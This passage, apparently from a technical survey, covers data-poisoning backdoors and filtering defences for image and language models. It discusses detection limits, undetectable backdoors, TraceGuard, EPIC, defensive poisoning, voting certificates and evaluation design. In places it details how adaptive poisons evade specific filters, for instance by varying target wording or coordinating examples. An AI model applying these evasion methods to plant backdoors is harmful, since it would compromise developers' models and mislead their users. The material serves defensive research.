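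These calculations assume that the examples are independent, but an attacker can coordinate them. Suppose honest writers end half of their answers, at random, with a question to the reader. An attacker tosses a coin once and then ends either every answer that way or none. Each of the attacker's answers, on its own, is as likely to end with a question as a clean one, so a filter that checks each answer separately for this feature has an advantage of exactly zero. A model trained on the attacker's answers would learn to end with a question always or never, and examining 20 of them together is enough to make the pattern obvious. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, conclude more generally that defences which judge examples one at a time are fundamentally limited.

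### Why rare triggers escape the limit

The limit on thin poison doesn't protect against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because each poisoned example differs greatly from clean data. Suppose the trigger appears in every poisoned example but in only one in a billion clean examples. At a 1% poison share, the trigger alone contributes about 0.15 nats per example, over a million times as much as thin poison at the same share. Over 10,000 examples, that adds up to about 1,500 nats, enough to allow an effect of any size.

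Adding clean examples dilutes a slight difference in a common feature, but it can't hide a trigger that those examples almost never contain. This fits the finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues that the number of poisons an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

A large divergence also makes detection easy for anyone who knows the trigger. The chance that 10,000 clean examples contain it at all is about 1 in 100,000, so a single match is strong evidence of poisoning. But real text is full of names, addresses and misspellings that appear almost nowhere else, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious reason to single it out from these. Thin poison is hard to find for a different reason, which is that each example provides too little evidence.

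### A proof that effective poison is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for classifiers that appears to settle whether an effective poison must be detectable. The theorem assumes an attacker who selects some training examples, changes their inputs and labels by a fixed or random rule, and returns them to the dataset. It places no limit on the attacker's computing power.

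Their test uses conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible labels for an input. It first scores how badly an input x with label y fits a dataset D. The p-value p(D, x, y) is the share of examples, including (x, y) itself, that fit no better than (x, y). The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a threshold ε. If the new example comes from the same source as D, the set contains its true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

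The conformal separability test compares a clean dataset D with a suspect dataset D′ at a single input:

s(x) = max over labels y of min( p(D, x, y), p(D′, x, y) )

If s(x) is at most ε, the two prediction sets have no label in common. For two independent clean datasets, this happens with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% when ε = 0.05.

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label military jets as airliners whenever the picture contains a small coloured square. For one such picture, the p-values might be:

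| Label | Clean data | Poisoned data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military jet | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Airliner | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The score is 0.02, so the test flags the picture. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective at an input if the attacker's label is absent from the clean prediction set and is the only label in the poisoned one. The two sets can't overlap, so the test has to flag the input. The proof is short because the definition of an effective attack already includes the difference the test looks for. Like the data-processing argument, the proof relies on the poison changing the answer.

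An attack can succeed without meeting this definition. If the poisoned p-value for "military jet" were 0.06 instead of 0.02, the classifier would still prefer "airliner", but the score would be 0.06 and the test would miss the attack. The attacker would have accepted a less confident misclassification to pass the test. Raising ε to 0.1 would catch this version but would also raise the guaranteed limit on false alarms to 19%.

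The test also requires a dataset known to be clean. Esfandiari and colleagues have in mind a dataset that was clean at some point and may have changed since, and they don't know how much clean data the test needs. The test requires a finite list of labels too, so it doesn't apply directly to free-form responses. Their definition leaves out some attacks that add new examples, and they didn't rule out poison with exactly the same distribution as clean data.

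In the experiments on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, a patch attack succeeded essentially every time. At ε = 0.05, the test missed 1.4% of patched images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. The experiments also included Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that slightly changes some training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. It succeeded in 35% of runs, and the test missed 9% of the attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

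These are good results, but they concern test inputs rather than training examples. The experimenters had the trigger and could put it on 500 images, whereas a developer screening delivered data has no triggered images to test. Esfandiari and colleagues estimate that their method would reduce the success of Witches' Brew to 3.5%, but they don't report retraining a model on the filtered data.

Their formal claim is that an efficient algorithm can recognise an attack with probability better than guessing, which is far from enough to clean a dataset. For example, a filter that flags 51% of poisons and 49% of clean examples does better than guessing. If 100 of 10,000 examples were poisons, it would discard about 4,900 examples and leave 49 poisons, reducing the poison share from 1% to 0.96%.

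### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that detecting a backdoor is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. But a dataset with no poison could also contain many cats in hats. Some natural patterns also work like backdoors. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", even though no attacker altered the training data.

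This is compatible with the data-processing argument. The dataset with added hats differs from the original, and someone who knew how many cats in hats to expect could detect the change. A developer without that knowledge might receive the same dataset from an attacker or from an honest photographer who likes hats. Any test gives the same result on the same data, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

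Every filter therefore relies on an assumption about how poison differs from natural patterns, and an attacker can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption tied to the attack's success, and proposed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the average confidence with which a model gives examples containing a feature their training labels, when k other training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is

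strength(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The strength is the difference that one more example makes to g. In a working backdoor, g is low with no poisons and high with all of them, so the strength must be large somewhere in between.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models for each experiment, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10. They used these models to estimate how each training example affects a model's output on every other example, then searched for the group of examples that most strengthen one another. If the trigger is strong enough and the estimates are accurate enough, this group provably consists of the poisons. Finding the group exactly is NP-hard, so they used an approximate search.

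Eight attacks reduced accuracy on triggered images to between 11% and 76%. Discarding the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in one case) and retraining raised accuracy on those images to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

The assumption failed at first for one attack, which poisoned 5% of the data. Half of the dataset still contained so many poisons that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data solved the problem, but the initial failure shows that an attacker might hide a backdoor from this filter by adding more poison. Khaddaj and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the method.

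They defend the assumption that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. That is true, but an attacker only needs a trigger that works. If a natural pattern appears in as many examples as the poison and has a stronger effect, the filter may discard the examples with that pattern and keep the poison.

### Secret keys and the limits of poisoning

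Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a client. In one construction, the company follows the agreed algorithm on the client's data but replaces the random numbers that set the first layer of a small network with numbers that contain a hidden key. Someone with the key can reverse the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly. If certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard to solve, nobody without the key can efficiently tell the model from an honestly trained one, even given all its weights and the training data.

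The data-processing argument doesn't exclude this attack, because the difference lies in the random numbers and the training data are clean, so a data filter has nothing to detect. But a contractor who only supplies fine-tuning data can't choose the developer's random numbers, so the proof doesn't show that the contractor's poison would be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoning would probably be detectable, and cited the spectral filter of Tran and colleagues. Adaptive attacks have since passed that filter, which weakens this reason.

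Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a better argument for attacks in which the model learns the rule that defines the trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs should trigger the backdoor. A developer with 1,000 examples of the same kind can train a model the same way to recognise triggers equally well. A rule too complicated for the developer to learn from examples is therefore also too complicated for the poisoned model to learn.

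Kaneko tested this on four language models with rules about lists of numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the poisoned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined every position using secret weights, both the poisoned models and the defender's models performed at chance. This also explains why the secret selection of images in the earlier example couldn't work as a trigger. A random selection has no rule that a model could apply to new images.

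The developer still needs correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko identifies obtaining them as the remaining barrier. An existing method for searching a model for its trigger supplied good enough labels when the rule required one or two particular strings in the input. With more strings, the developer needed more examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not noticing that a dataset contains a backdoor. It also doesn't cover poisons whose inputs the attacker has optimised against a secret key.

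### A test for every attack, but no test for all attacks

The answer depends on whether the attacker or the developer chooses first. For every poison that works, some test of the whole dataset has an advantage at least as large as the poison's potency, so in this sense an effective poison must be detectable. But the developer has to choose the test first, and an adaptive attacker then chooses a poison that passes it. The data-processing argument doesn't provide one test that works against every poison, or a way to find the right test without knowing the attack.

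The impossibility results also do not rule out a test that catches every effective poison for a developer with full knowledge of the clean data, though no real developer has that knowledge. Pichler and colleagues show that no test can catch every attack, even when the developer knows the clean distribution exactly, but their result depends on including attacks that have no effect on the model. Khaddaj and colleagues consider attacks that work, but their argument assumes the developer doesn't know what clean data should contain.

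The inequality applies to filtered data too. If a model trained on the filtered poisoned data does what the attacker wants 60 percentage points more often than one trained on filtered clean data, the two filtered datasets are at least 0.6 apart. So if an adaptive poison passes a filter and keeps its effect, the attacker has hidden only the difference that the filter measures, and some other test of the same data would have detected the poison. If the attacker removed every statistical difference between the filtered datasets, the poison would have no effect.

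## Designing filters for attackers who know them

An attacker who knows a filter only has to hide the difference it measures, so the developer should measure something the attack needs in order to work. Poisons must change what the model learns, and a small number of them usually have to act together to do so.

*TraceGuard*, published in September 2026, applies this idea to datasets that pair images with text. The paper also measures how much potency poison loses when an attacker designs it to evade the filter.

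### Looking for what the attack needs

Suppose the poisons contain m patterns, such as a trigger or a false link between two concepts, and the attack succeeds if it raises some measure of the attacker's behaviour by at least κ. To a first approximation, the effects of the patterns add up:

increase = ε × (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₘ) + R

Here ε is the poison share, R is whatever the approximation misses, and I for each pattern is the fraction of the poisons that contain it multiplied by their average effect. If R is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, at least one pattern must satisfy

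I ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε × m)

With κ = 0.5, |R| = 0.1, a poison share of 1% and two patterns, one pattern must have an I of at least 20. If the poison share is 0.1%, that minimum rises to 200. An attack with few poisons therefore needs a pattern that strongly affects training. But at the 1% share, spreading the effect over 20 patterns instead of two lowers the minimum from 20 to 2, so the argument is much weaker against poison spread over many patterns.

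Poisons reinforce one another when training on each of them changes the model's weights in a similar direction. In a linear layer, the similarity of two examples' weight gradients is the similarity of their inputs to the layer multiplied by the similarity of their gradients at its output. Poisons with the same goal have similar output gradients, so they reinforce one another strongly if the model also represents them similarly.

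The developer can't observe these pushes before training, so TraceGuard uses six features to look for visible traces of them. The first two check whether the 10 examples with the most similar images to a given example also have similar texts, and whether the 10 with the most similar texts also have similar images. If poisons pair pictures of many unrelated objects with captions about one brand, their texts will be similar but their images won't. The third feature measures how much similarity is lost between images and texts. The fourth compares two routes through the data, one from an example to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, and one in the opposite order. The last two measure how common an example's most frequent short phrase is in the dataset, and whether deleting a short phrase makes the text fit better with the texts of similar images.

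TraceGuard turns these features into five rankings and looks for examples near the top of several. It then adjusts the selection, for instance by adding examples that share a rare phrase with the suspicious ones. The amount it discards depends on the dataset.

The argument about influence doesn't prove that these features separate poison from clean data, so the researchers tested this by weakening five attacks without changing the number of poisons. The features moved closer to their clean values as the attacks got weaker. At a 5% false positive rate, the best feature caught 90% of the full-strength poisons from Shadowcast, an attack that makes a model describe one concept as another. A standard score for how well an image matches its text caught 2%. For another attack, BadCLIP, the best single feature caught only 28%.

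Over 19 attack configurations, the full method had an average recall of 98.4% at a false positive rate of 5.4%. The next best filter, which uses pretrained models to check whether image and text match, had 46.9% recall at a false positive rate of 23.0%. For models trained on the filtered data, the attack success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations.

### What evasion cost the attacker

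In the adaptive tests, the attacker knew the whole method and used the same pretrained encoders, the networks that turn images and texts into embeddings. They altered the images so that the image and text neighbourhoods agreed better, varied the wording of the target text, or did both. BadCLIP++ is a backdoor attack on image-text models, and Text-Guided Backdoor targets models that search for images. The figures are averages over three training runs.

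| Attack | What the attacker changed | Success, no filter | Recall | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | Nothing | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images | 8.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Text (four wordings) | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and text (four wordings) | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Nothing | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Text (two wordings) | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
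| Text-Guided Backdoor | Text (eight wordings) | 11.5% | 29.3% | 28.8% |

For BadCLIP++, changing both images and text reduced the filter's recall from 100% to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success without a filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. A model trained with every poison removed scored 5.6%, so the hidden poison had little effect left. Changing the images alone weakened the attack almost as much but left recall at 99.7%. This way of altering images therefore ruined the attack whether or not it fooled the filter, and a better method might preserve more of the effect.

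Text-Guided Backdoor had the opposite result. The attack didn't need the repeated wording that helped TraceGuard find its poison. Using two wordings instead of one, about the simplest change an attacker could make, reduced TraceGuard's recall to 12.7% with no measurable loss of potency, and success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Individual runs varied widely, and with eight wordings the attack did better after filtering than before, but the fall in recall is clear.

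*Through the Stealth Lens* tested a similar principle on passages that a model retrieves to answer a question, rather than on training data. If one planted passage out of ten determines the answer, the model probably gives it an unusually large share of its attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input affects the output. The paper's filter discards the passage with the largest share when the shares are too uneven. It also discarded at least one passage for about a quarter of the questions that had no planted passage.

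The adaptive attacker searched for passages that produced the planted answer while keeping the attention more even. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average, compared with about 7% for ordinary planted passages on the same models and datasets. The comparison is rough because the adaptive test used only 20 questions per dataset, mostly ones where the original attack had worked. The search took up to 18,617 seconds (more than five hours) for a single question. Search time would matter less in data poisoning, where an attacker optimises the poisons once and the trained model may keep the behaviour for as long as people use it.

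### When high recall isn't enough

The ToxicTextCLIP attack poisons the text in image-text data. The TraceGuard filter removed 91.3% of its poisons, but the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after filtering, compared with 93.1% without a filter. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed only the poisons that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean examples, and the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time. Removing every poison reduced this to 1.6%. The few poisons that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack, so a developer who judged the filter by its recall would have greatly overestimated its protection.

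TraceGuard also performed poorly at some low poison shares. When the researchers varied the share of BadCLIP++ poison, the filter caught none of it at the four shares they tested below 5%, although it discarded 10% of each dataset. A low share can't be the whole explanation, because TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, where the reported rates imply a share of only about 0.3%. The rest of the dataset seems to matter too, since the filter caught less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison when the researchers mixed it with three other attacks.

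On datasets with no poison, TraceGuard discarded 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it discarded 41.4% of one source and 5.7% of another. It always discards a minimum amount, even when no clear group of suspicious examples appears, so it can't identify a dataset as clean. Natural data also contain repeated phrases and unusual pairings.

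### Defences that work during training

Recall can be misleading because a small share of the poisons may be enough for an attack to succeed. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) measured this share for gradient matching, also known as Witches' Brew, an attack that targets one chosen picture. When the developer trained a network from scratch, the smallest group of poisons that could make the attack succeed without the others was only 8% of the 500 poisons. A filter could therefore reach 92% recall by removing the others, and the attack could still succeed. When the developer retrained only the last layer, about 90% of the poisons in a different attack were effective.

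The effective poisons start as different ordinary images, and training pulls each one's gradient towards that of the chosen picture along a different path, so they become isolated from other examples. EPIC, the defence Yang and colleagues built on this finding, repeatedly picks representative examples from each class during training. It assigns every other example to the representative with the most similar gradient, then drops any representative that has no examples assigned to it.

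EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. With a milder setting, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%. When the developer fine-tuned an existing network, EPIC reduced another attack's success rate from 80% to 0% with no loss of accuracy. It was less effective against the Sleeper Agent backdoor, which still worked 11.6% of the time.

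None of these attackers knew about EPIC. An attacker who did would try to give the poisons similar gradients so that they formed a group. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and to weaken the attack, but they didn't test it. Koh and colleagues proved that poisons for linear classifiers can be close together without losing strength, so the expectation needs testing on neural networks. TraceGuard, which looks for shared patterns, might catch such a group. Using both defences could therefore make evasion harder, but neither paper includes a test of the combination.

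In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues keep all the data and train the network to resist poison. At each step, the developer randomly splits a batch of images into simulated poisons and simulated targets. A short attack alters the simulated poisons so that training on them would make the network mislabel the targets. The developer then trains the network on both groups with their original labels.

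They tested this defence against attackers who prepared their poisons on a network trained in the same way. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials on an undefended network but in none of the 20 trials on the defended one. With so few trials, its true success rate against the defence could still be as high as about 14%. The success rate of another attack, MetaPoison, fell from 69.5% to 10%.

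In a test where the developer retrained only the last layer, an attack still succeeded 90% of the time when simulated poisons made up a quarter of each training batch. When they made up three quarters, the attack succeeded 10% of the time, but accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.6% and training took about five times as long.

How well the defence works also depends on which triggers the developer simulates. Training with patches of random noise reduced the success of a noise-patch backdoor from 69.9% to 29.8%, but reduced the success of a small-logo backdoor only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Training with patches copied from other training images reduced the success of both to about 26%. An attacker who knew that the developer had simulated only noise would choose something like the logo. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) applies defensive poisoning to instruction-tuned language models, where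 the range of possible triggers is much wider.

### Voting among separately trained models

Voting doesn't require random samples of the data. In deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, the developer splits the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains a model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. Each poison is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, k poisons can't change the result as long as

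V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If the vote is 70 to 20, for example, 24 poisons can't change the answer, however well the attacker disguises them. This guarantee applies to individual answers, so it can cover an input that contains a trigger, whereas the certificates for outlier removal limit the average error.

Free-form text is harder to certify because a poison that changes one token can change everything after it, and because many changes are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes stability (no token changes) from validity (the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output).

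Suppose 100 models vote on which tool an AI agent should use, with 50 votes for tool A, 40 for tool B and 10 for tool C. Five poisons might be enough to switch the choice from A to B. The attacker needs at least 24 to make C win. That would give C 34 votes and leave A and B with 33 each. If only C is dangerous, the agent is much safer than the narrow margin between A and B suggests.

In tests with real backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Ghitu and Wicker also certified an agent's tool choices against an attacker who changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. Their guarantees were considerably stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for direct preference optimisation. The main drawback is that, after training, the developer has to run every model for each answer. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees.

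Each model also needs enough data to learn the task. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates the largest useful number of models by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples one model needs. A developer with 10,000 examples could train 20 models if each needs 500. Even a unanimous vote would then be certified against only nine poisons, fewer than the 25 that Chaudhari and colleagues used to slant a model's answers.

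Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then no defence can tolerate more than a constant times N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. They prove this for several simple tasks, including one in which the examples of each class follow a normal distribution.

The reasoning resembles the argument that effective poison must leave evidence. Suppose two possible sources of data require different answers, and the total variation distance between them is 0.01. A learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell them apart. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, an attacker who changes about 100 can make one source look exactly like the other. This attacker knows the clean distribution and can delete examples as well as add them. A contractor usually can't delete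 other people's data, so a real developer may be able to tolerate more poison than the conjecture implies.

If the conjecture is right, a developer can strengthen voting by finding methods that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified robustness of voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on German traffic signs, without losing accuracy, just by changing how they varied the training images. A pretrained language model that can learn a task from a few dozen examples would likewise let a developer split the dataset into many more parts. Because a larger dataset can also be split into more parts, the number of poisons that a backdoor needs can grow with the dataset under voting instead of staying nearly constant.

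### Secret filters, supplier limits and trusted data

Keeping a filter secret, or choosing it at random, should make evasion harder, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Adaptive attacks on ASSET mostly failed when the developer used a different network from the one the attacker expected. *TraceGuard*'s recall on BadCLIP++ was 100% with one pretrained encoder and 1% with another, so a developer who chose an encoder at random might surprise an adaptive attacker, but might also choose one that misses ordinary poison.

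Suppose a developer picks one of four filters at random, and each discards 5% of the clean data. An attacker whose poison passes only one of the four has a 25% chance of success. Running all four filters would stop this attacker but could discard up to 20% of the clean data. An attacker with enough poisons could defeat the random choice by designing a quarter of them for each filter, if a quarter is enough to plant the backdoor. Randomising also helps little when one design passes every filter, as Koh and colleagues' poisons did with all five filters they faced.

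Limiting how much data each supplier can contribute directly reduces the share that can be poisoned. If no supplier may provide more than 50 of 10,000 examples, a single malicious one controls at most 0.5% of the data. That would probably stop an attack like Phantom Transfer, which needs to poison a large share of the data. But it would still allow twice as many poisons as Chaudhari and colleagues used.

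Voting makes records of who supplied what more useful. If the developer puts everything from one supplier into the same part, that supplier can change only one vote, no matter how many poisons it submits. The k in the voting formula then counts malicious suppliers instead of poisons. The consensus method of Narang and colleagues also keeps suppliers' data apart, but it produces a single model, which takes less compute to run. Both methods require the developer to check who the suppliers are, so that one attacker can't pose as several.

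A good detector needs knowledge of clean data, and trusted examples provide some of it. Geiping and colleagues object that once someone has breached the data pipeline, the developer may be unable to tell which data are clean. Their method needs no trusted data, and neither do EPIC and the regression filter BayesClean. A developer can partly answer the objection by writing a reference set in-house and storing it separately from purchased data. The set must cover the same tasks as the purchased data, or a filter may treat every example of a new skill as suspicious.

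A reference set also helps interpret a filter's results. If a filter discards 8% of the trusted examples, the fact that it discards 8% of a contractor's examples is no evidence of poisoning.

### How to evaluate a filter

To test a filter against an attacker who knows it, a developer can compare models trained on several versions of the data.

| Training data | What the result measures |
|---|---|
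| Clean data, unfiltered | Normal behaviour and accuracy |
| Clean data after filtering | The filter's cost when nobody attacks |
| Data with the original poison, unfiltered | Potency before adaptation |
| Data with adaptive poison, unfiltered | Potency after adaptation |
| Data with adaptive poison after filtering | Surviving effect |
| Data with adaptive poison after random removal of the same number of examples | The effect of simply having less data |
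| Filtered data with any remaining poisons removed | The harm done by the poisons that the filter missed |

The attacker in the evaluation should know the filter, its threshold and any pretrained models it uses, but not secrets that the developer can easily replace. The attacker should try several trade-offs between potency and stealth, and the evaluation should report the one that keeps the most effect after filtering. The version that the filter catches least often may be nearly harmless, as the BadCLIP++ test showed. The evaluation should also report the attack's success without a filter. Otherwise, a filter that catches none of the poison would look like a complete failure, even if attackers had to give up most of the poison's effect to evade it.

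Comparing a filter with random removal of the same number of examples shows whether the filter removed the right ones. In one set of runs, *TraceGuard* reduced the success of BadCLIP++ from 88.7% to 4.2%, while random removal left it at 88.8%. For Text-Guided Backdoor, random removal reduced average success from 34.4% to 28.4%, and individual runs differed by much more than those 6 points. Each comparison needs several runs because a single run could make a useless filter look effective.

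A filter's side effects include any loss of ordinary performance as well as false positives. Under the Shadowcast attack, accuracy on the ordinary task was 90.2% without a filter and 72.0% after TraceGuard, which also discarded some clean examples. Accuracy was even lower, at 69.5%, when the researchers removed all the poisons and kept every clean example. The poisons had apparently been helping the model with its ordinary task, but a developer who compared only the filtered and unfiltered models would have blamed the filter for the loss.

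Developers should measure false positive rates separately on clean datasets from several sources, because an average can hide that a filter removes almost half of one source. The full evaluation takes many training runs, which are expensive for a large language model. A developer who can't afford them all should at least train on the original poison without a filter, and on the adaptive poison with and without one.
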